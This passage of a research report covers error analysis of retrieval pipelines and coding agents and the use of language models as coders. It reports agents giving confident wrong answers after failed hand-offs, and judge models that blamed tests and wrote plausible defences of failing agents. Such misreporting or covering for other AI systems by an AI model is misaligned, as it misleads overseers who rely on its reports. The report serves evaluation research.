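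- With delegated search, there was no index. A planning agent sent a sub-agent to search the files for exact words and read them, and the sub-agent returned a condensed result.

Semantic search passed on 65.2 per cent of questions in this test. Delegated search, which is popular because it keeps irrelevant text out of the planner's context, passed on 46.2 per cent. Semantic search failed outright in 631 runs and delegated search in 990. The remaining answers were partly right, and nobody coded their errors.

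#### Who coded the failures

Each failure got one code for its mechanism (the behaviour that caused it) and one for its symptom (what was wrong with the answer). The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded all 1,621 failures from a shortened record of each run. To check the model's coding, two of the researchers independently coded 400 of the failures. Their kappa with each other was 0.78 for mechanisms and 0.86 for symptoms. After they settled their differences, their kappa with the model was 0.82.

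Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report the mechanisms as shares. The rates below assume 2,880 runs for each design:

| Mechanism | Semantic: share of failures | Delegated: share of failures | Semantic: rate per run | Delegated: rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination breakdown: the hand-off between planner and sub-agent yields no usable result | 0% | 41.8% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Retrieval miss: a long search never finds the right code | 53.6% | 24.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
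| Insufficient grounding: the agent answers after little or no reading | 18.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Evidence misinterpreted: the agent reads the right file but misreports it | 17.1% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Endless loop: the agent repeats itself or stalls without answering | 2.9% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Evidence-gathering failure: the tools return errors | 8.4% | 8.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% |

Most failures with semantic search happened because the search didn't find the right code. With delegated search, the most common cause of failure was the hand-off. Hand-off failures were hard to notice because the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer in 91 per cent of them.

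Symptoms differed much less between the two designs than mechanisms did. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.56 for design and mechanism and 0.16 for design and symptom. The most common symptom with both designs was a confident answer about the wrong piece of code. A team that coded only symptoms would have missed most of the difference between the two designs.

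Here too, some differences between systems shrink when errors are counted per run instead of per failure. The paper describes semantic search as more likely to deny that the requested code exists, because this happened in 14.9 per cent of its failures and 8.5 per cent of those with delegated search. Per run, the rates are 3.3 and 2.9 per cent. For wrong statements about the right piece of code, the difference appears only per run. They make up 15 per cent of failures for both designs, but occurred in 3.3 per cent of runs with semantic search and 5.2 per cent with delegated search.

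#### A category that only one design can have

An agent that works alone cannot have a coordination breakdown. Excluding failures coded that way, delegated search failed in 20.0 per cent of runs and semantic search in 21.9 per cent. However, each failure was assigned only one mechanism, and some of the excluded runs would probably have failed for another reason if the hand-off had worked. The lower rate therefore does not show that a better hand-off would make delegation the better design.

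The comparison also depends on how coders separate the categories. Suppose the sub-agent looks in the wrong file and the planner repeats what it reports. One coder could call this a retrieval miss and another a coordination breakdown. If every coordination breakdown were counted as a retrieval miss, the retrieval rate for delegated search would rise from 8.4 to 22.8 per cent, nearly double the 11.7 per cent for semantic search. The table therefore cannot show which design was better at finding code.

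#### Different models behind the two profiles

The two profiles also combine the four models in different proportions. Gemini 3 Flash rarely failed with semantic search but often did with delegated search, so it produced about 6 per cent of the semantic-search failures and 24 per cent of the delegated-search failures. If it fails in different ways from the other models, part of the difference between the profiles comes from the model and not the search design. Profiling each model separately would show how large that part is.

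### How the questions change the profile

A pipeline's error profile also depends on what people ask it. Leung and colleagues ran versions of their pipeline on three sets of questions, with these rates of error per question:

| Stage held responsible | DragonBall, English | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into passages | 7.7% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Search | 8.4% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
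| Reranking | 1.9% | 11.1% | 0.5% |
| Writing the answer | 8.8% | 10.3% | 18.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 35.7% | 24.7% |

The totals for English DragonBall and CLAPnq are close, but writing caused 33 per cent of the errors on DragonBall and 76 per cent on CLAPnq. In Chinese, reranking went from the smallest cause to the largest. Besides changing the questions, the researchers adjusted the passage size and the instructions for Chinese, and gave the model fewer passages for CLAPnq. The classifier's mistakes also affect these figures.

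In the student thesis *Failure analysis of RAG in healthcare*, Apawti (2026) tested a pipeline on guidelines for Dutch family doctors, changing only the type of question. The test used about 195 factual questions, which might ask for the criteria for a diagnosis, for example, and about 195 clinical questions, which describe a patient.

| | Factual questions | Clinical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No error found | 70.6% | 38.5% |
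| Missed retrieval | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| Fabricated content | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| Misinterpretation | 10.3% | 14.4% |

Fabrication was the most common of these errors for factual questions, and missed retrieval was the most common for clinical ones. Apawti suggests that patients' symptoms are worded differently from guidelines organised by diagnosis, which makes the right passage harder to find.

Each answer could have several codes, and many fabrications occurred where the search had also failed. Fabrication without a failed search affected about 8 per cent of factual questions and 10 per cent of clinical ones, so most of the apparent rise in fabrication came with the rise in failed searches. A language model assigned all the codes, with little checking by people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a threefold increase in failed searches is large enough to take seriously.

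These results also matter to anyone applying a published rate to their own users. This pipeline would miss a needed passage for about 14 per cent of a clinic's questions if 80 per cent of them were factual, and for 27 per cent if 80 per cent were clinical. Researchers should report rates for each type of question so that readers can do this calculation for their own mix. Magesh and colleagues make a similar point about their deliberately difficult questions, which they did not intend to represent lawyers' everyday use.

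### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both systems should answer the same questions, chosen before anyone sees the results, and preferably on the same days. If the aim is to compare search methods, they should also search the same documents. Practical Law did not have the court decisions that its competitors could search, so some of its failures reflect what the company put in the database.

The same coders should apply the same frozen codebook to both systems, with the answers mixed in random order. If a team codes all of system A's errors in March and all of system B's in April, any change in the coders' habits will look like a difference between the systems.

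Coders should not know which system wrote an answer. When Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested the automatic grading, three outside engineers graded 800 answers without knowing the model or the design behind them. Neither they nor Magesh and colleagues describe any blinding for the coding of causes. Blinding is much harder there because a trace that mentions a sub-agent reveals the design. A team can at least have coders make their final decisions about which claims are wrong before they open the traces, using answers without product names or distinctive formatting. The people who assign causes should have no stake in the result.

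Coders also need equally good logs for both systems, because they miss retrieval errors when the logs are poorer. If one system's log contains more than the other's, the fairest solution is to hide the extra records from coders during the comparison and use them afterwards to diagnose that system alone.

Even with equal records, coders may find errors more easily in one system's answers. The outside engineers agreed less with the automatic grader on answers from delegated search (kappa 0.69) than on those from semantic search (0.78), possibly because the delegated answers were longer and more complex. This is another reason to test coders separately on each system.

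To account for answer length, researchers can report errors per claim as well as per answer. They also need a rule for refusals that does not depend on wording. For questions with a false premise, Magesh and colleagues counted "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct but "I cannot provide you with any information on this topic" as a refusal. The distinction is reasonable because only the first tells the user that a search found nothing, but a product could move from one category to the other by changing a stock phrase. Readers can see the effect if researchers report the refusal rate separately and give error rates with and without refusals.

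Time limits raise a similar problem. The code study stopped every run after 15 minutes or 80 steps and counted the unfinished ones as failures. Delegated search made far more tool calls with most of the models, so the same limits may have been stricter for it. A study should report how many runs from each system reached either limit.

Finally, the main codes should be ones that could apply to every system being compared. A pipeline without a reranker can't have a reranking error, and GPT-4 answering without a search can't have a retrieval error, so a zero in those categories is not evidence of quality. In the code study, coders could ask of both designs whether the needed source code reached the agent that wrote the answer. If it did not, the main code is "retrieval error", and a subcode records whether the search missed the source code or the sub-agent found it but failed to pass it on.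 Researchers can then compare the designs on the main code and use the subcodes to decide what to repair in each.

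## Using language models as coders

A fair comparison of two systems can require several hundred coded errors from each, more than most teams can code by hand. A language model can code them far more quickly. Models are better at detecting that an answer is wrong than at identifying why, so whether their codes are good enough depends on the type of judgement.

### An automatic classifier for pipeline errors

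Leung and colleagues ran the most direct test on a pipeline that searches documents. In their classifier, GPT-4o compares each answer with the reference answer and flags the wrong ones. Fixed rules then assign each wrong answer to a stage of the pipeline, and GPT-4o-mini picks an error type within that stage.

People checked 406 of the flagged answers and confirmed that 377 (93 per cent) were wrong. The researchers report no similar check of the answers GPT-4o did not flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

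The classifier did much worse on causes. It chose the same stage as people for 218 of the 377 answers (57.8 per cent) and the same error type in only 40.3 per cent of cases.

| | Classifier: cutting | Classifier: search | Classifier: reranking | Classifier: writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: cutting** | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| **People: search** | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| **People: reranking** | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
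| **People: writing** | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| **Total** | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

Leung and colleagues do not report kappa, but the figures in this table give a value of 0.41, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 0.48. Merging the three stages that precede writing into one category raises agreement to 76 per cent but leaves kappa at 0.41. The classifier therefore had trouble even distinguishing faults in the model that wrote the answer from faults that arose earlier.

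The language-model coder assigned 122 errors to the writing stage, while human coders assigned 93. One reason is that it codes a writing error whenever more than half of the needed pieces of text reached the model that wrote the answer, even if the search missed an essential one.

The classifier also assigns an error to "writing" when it finds no needed piece. Leung and colleagues meant this rule for questions that the documents cannot answer. But GPT-4o-mini decides which pieces are needed, and a piece counts only if the model selects it in at least nine of ten runs. If its selections vary so much between runs that no piece qualifies, the classifier also assigns the error to writing.

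The rules still worked better than a model alone. When GPT-4o-mini received all the records at once and chose among the sixteen types, it agreed with people on the stage in 41.1 per cent of cases. Asking it about each stage in order raised this to 47.5 per cent, but the model identified no cutting errors correctly. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Some of the disagreement may not be due to classifier errors. The researchers did the hand coding themselves and don't report how often two of them agreed, so two people might also have differed on many of these answers. To check this, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that two people who did not help set the reference codes should code a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. If they disagree with the reference codes about as often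 as the model does, a better prompt is unlikely to help much.

Xu and colleagues also give a formula that divides the model's errors between those due to the model and those due to the task. It is designed for ordered grades such as severity, and it attributes only half of the errors to the task even when people make exactly as many errors as the model. The model's and people's error rates are easier to interpret side by side.

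### Repeated runs can agree on the wrong code

It is unsafe to treat a model's codes as reliable because they are consistent across repeated runs, as some teams do. GPT-4o-mini classified each of 832 wrong answers ten times, and the most common error type became the code. All ten runs agreed for 388 answers (47 per cent), and at least eight agreed for 635 (76 per cent). Yet the resulting codes matched people's in only 40.3 per cent of the cases that people had coded.

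One reason is that the ten runs chose only among the types in the stage the rules had already selected. If the rules wrongly selected reranking, all ten runs could agree on "low recall" and none could be right. Repetition reveals random variation but not faults in the instructions, the records or the model that affect every run in the same way.

### What newer models can do

Newer models can come close to human agreement when the categories are broad and the model can check the evidence. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people and GPT-5.2 Codex judged whether failures by coding agents were the agent's fault or came from a defect in the test, such as an ambiguous task or a broken environment. Agreement between people had a kappa of 0.929, and GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run the code and the tests, reached 0.833. In the comparison of two code-search designs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise reached 0.82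 with the codes that two people had settled on.

Finding the exact step that caused a failure is much harder. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested several models on this task, including GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026. The table shows how often it picked the step marked as the cause:

| Collection of failed runs | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step |
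|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | 16% | 27% | 32% |
| Who&When, team designed by hand | 6% | 18% | 19% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 15% | 29% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 33% | 64% |

In the first four rows, people marked the step with the error, and some of the different steps that the model chose may also have been defensible. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by planting an error at a known step in a successful run. Its runs are short, averaging about six steps, which partly explains the higher scores.

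Planted errors can also be easy to find from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. A simple program that weighed the words in each step separately found the planted error in every run. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 57 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent.

The researchers then trained small language models on the correct labels, and these scored almost 100 per cent. However, planting the error had also stopped the software from recording the agent's reasoning after that step, and the trained models relied on this gap. When the researchers filled it with plausible reasoning, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9 points.

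In another collection, which mixed planted and natural failures, a similar word-based program located 66 per cent of the planted errors but 20 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. A team that tests a model coder with planted errors should therefore also test it on natural errors that people have coded.

Models are also useful for drafting a category list. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, had models explain 297 errors without a codebook. The strongest models' explanations matched a person's in about two thirds of cases, as judged by another model.

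A model's draft may mostly list symptoms rather than causes, though. For one set of biomedical questions, a person's list included two misread documents and two irrelevant search results. GPT-4o's list had one irrelevant search result and no misreadings, and mostly described how the answers differed from the reference.

### How studies report a model's codes

To train their own program, Jin and colleagues needed a cause for each of 1,496 failed runs. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the whole trace and named the step responsible. All three agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People decided the remaining 384.

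This procedure saves work, but people review only the cases where the models disagree, so they miss any mistake that all three models share. The researchers describe no human check of the 1,112 codes that the votes settled, even though GPT-5.6 Luna, reading whole traces in the same way, matched people's codes in at most 27 per cent of natural failures.

The voted codes contain useful information. The program trained on them found the step that people had marked in 45 per cent of one group of Who&When runs and 33 per cent of the other, more than any other method tested. But a team that wants to count causes should also have people code a random sample of the unanimous cases.

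Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) report a model's agreement more carefully in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They collected 1,196 failures of agent software from GitHub and 397 from research papers, and sorted them into 65 types. One person and DeepSeek-V3.1 coded all of them. A second person then coded a sample of 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers, without seeing the earlier codes or the model's output.

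| Kappa for the type of failure | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| First person and model | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| First person and second person | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues call the first row "human–LLM agreement" and don't present it as reliability between people. A reader who saw only the 0.81 for the GitHub failures would have thought that people could apply the codes more consistently than they did.

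The two rows cover different samples, which may explain some of the gap. Anchoring, in which a coder drifts towards a suggested answer, may also explain some of it. The study used a model's suggestions as candidate codes, so the first person may have leaned towards them. The second person did not see those suggestions, which made the test fairer.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* presents a model's agreement with people as reliability between coders. The OPPO team had models from five companies write the first notes for its list of failures, so that their biases would differ. Software then merged similar concepts and discarded rare ones, which is a poor rule if a rare failure could be dangerous.

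To test the finished list, the team compared the codes of four experts with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alpha averaged 0.82 for one agent's reports and 0.85 for another's. These figures cover only the three broad categories (reasoning, retrieval and generation), not the 14 types within them. They measure how well the model matched the experts and don't indicate whether two experts would code a new report alike.

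### When the coder resembles the system it judges

The OPPO team's check covered only reports from two agents, WebThinker and OpenManus. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which had the study's highest average score on its failure measure, is from the same model family as the coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study contains no evidence that the coder was biased towards Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, but the check could not have detected such a bias because it included none of that agent's reports.

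A model used as a coder can make the same errors as the system it is checking. Suppose a pipeline reports the approved 4.2 million as the final 2024 road budget because its model missed the revision to 3.8 million. If the same model codes the answer, it may miss the revision again and mark the claim correct. Using a model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different companies' models are trained on much of the same text.

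Model coders can also be consistently biased. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the test and wrote plausible defences of the agent. A larger sample would not remove such a bias, and a persuasive explanation could mislead a human reviewer.

### Dividing the work between people and models

People should write the codebook, because they have to decide what counts as a cause and which differences matter for repairs. A model can then suggest missing categories, preferably after people have made their own notes. The rest of the work can follow four steps:

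1. The team refines the model's instructions on trial outputs, then freezes both the instructions and the codebook.
2. Two people double-code a random sample of the errors without seeing the model's codes, and settle their differences after measuring agreement.
3. The model codes all the errors, including the sample, and quotes the passage or log entry that supports each code.
4. The team uses the sample to measure the model's mistakes and correct its totals.

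People can also review the cases where the model is uncertain or assigns a rare cause. Those cases help with repairs, but they should not be added to the random sample because they are probably harder than average.

The same approach works for finding wrong claims. The sample must then include answers the model did not flag, because a team that checks only flagged answers won't find the wrong claims the model missed.

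### Correcting the model's totals

Suppose a team has 1,000 wrong claims. A model codes all of them, and people code a random 100:

| | Model: retrieval | Model: other cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: retrieval** | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| **People: other cause** | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| **Total** | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The model's codes match people's codes for 90 per cent of the sample, but it assigns "retrieval" too often. It assigns that code to 342 (38 per cent) of the 900 claims that people did not code.

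Using the people's codes for the 100 claims and the model's for the other 900 corrects the model's mistakes in only a tenth of the data. The result is (30 + 342)/1,000, or 37 per cent. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that combining codes in this way can leave the result biased.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses the sample to correct the whole total. The team takes the model's share among the uncoded claims and subtracts the amount by which the model exceeded people in the sample:

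corrected share = 38% − (36% − 30%) = 32%

This method works even when the model is biased, because a random sample gives an estimate of the bias that is correct on average. Unlike the correction for sensitivity and specificity, it doesn't need separate estimates of how often the model misses a cause and how often it assigns one wrongly.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the corrected share, which can be written as:

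*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*d* − *b*²)/*m*

Here *p* is the model's retrieval share among the *n* claims that only the model coded. Among the *m* claims that people also coded, *d* is the share on which people and the model disagree, and *b* is the difference between their retrieval shares. In the example, the variance is 0.38 × 0.62/900 + (0.10 − 0.06²)/100, or 0.00123, so the standard error is 0.035 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 25 to 39 per cent.

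| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's 100 codes alone | 30% | 21–39% |
| Model's 1,000 codes alone | 38% | 35–41% |
| Model's codes corrected by the sample | 32% | 25–39% |

The interval from the model's codes alone is the narrowest, but it doesn't account for the model's bias. The corrected interval is about as narrow as people would get by coding 175 claims themselves, so using the model has saved them from coding about 75 claims.

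A less accurate model saves much less work. Leung and colleagues' classifier disagreed with people in 24 per cent of cases about whether the writing stage was at fault. With that much disagreement, simply subtracting the difference would give a wider interval than using the people's codes alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy, multiplying all the model's codes by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0 the model's codes have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. For that classifier the best weight would be about 0.4. Even with unlimited codes from it, the gain would equal that from having people code about a fifth more errors.

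If the model outputs a probability for each cause, the team should keep those probabilities as well as the top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using them can increase the precision of estimates corrected with human codes.

For the correction to work, each claim needs a known chance of entering the sample, and the team should fix the sample's size in advance. If people keep coding until the result looks clear, the usual confidence intervals no longer hold. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) explains this problem and develops intervals that remain valid when people stop early.

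A correct overall total can also hide errors within groups. If the model overuses "retrieval" for long answers and underuses it for short ones, the errors may cancel in the total but distort a comparison between long and short answers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a related problem in models' labels for web forum comments. The models' agreement with human labels did not reveal the distortion, and correcting for their measured error rates did not remove it. A team comparing groups or systems should draw a random sample from each and calculate a separate correction for each.

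Prediction-powered inference treats the human coders' codes as correct. In the example, 32 per cent estimates what people would have found if they had coded all 1,000 claims. If their codebook leads them to code reranking failures as misreadings, the corrected total will contain the same error.
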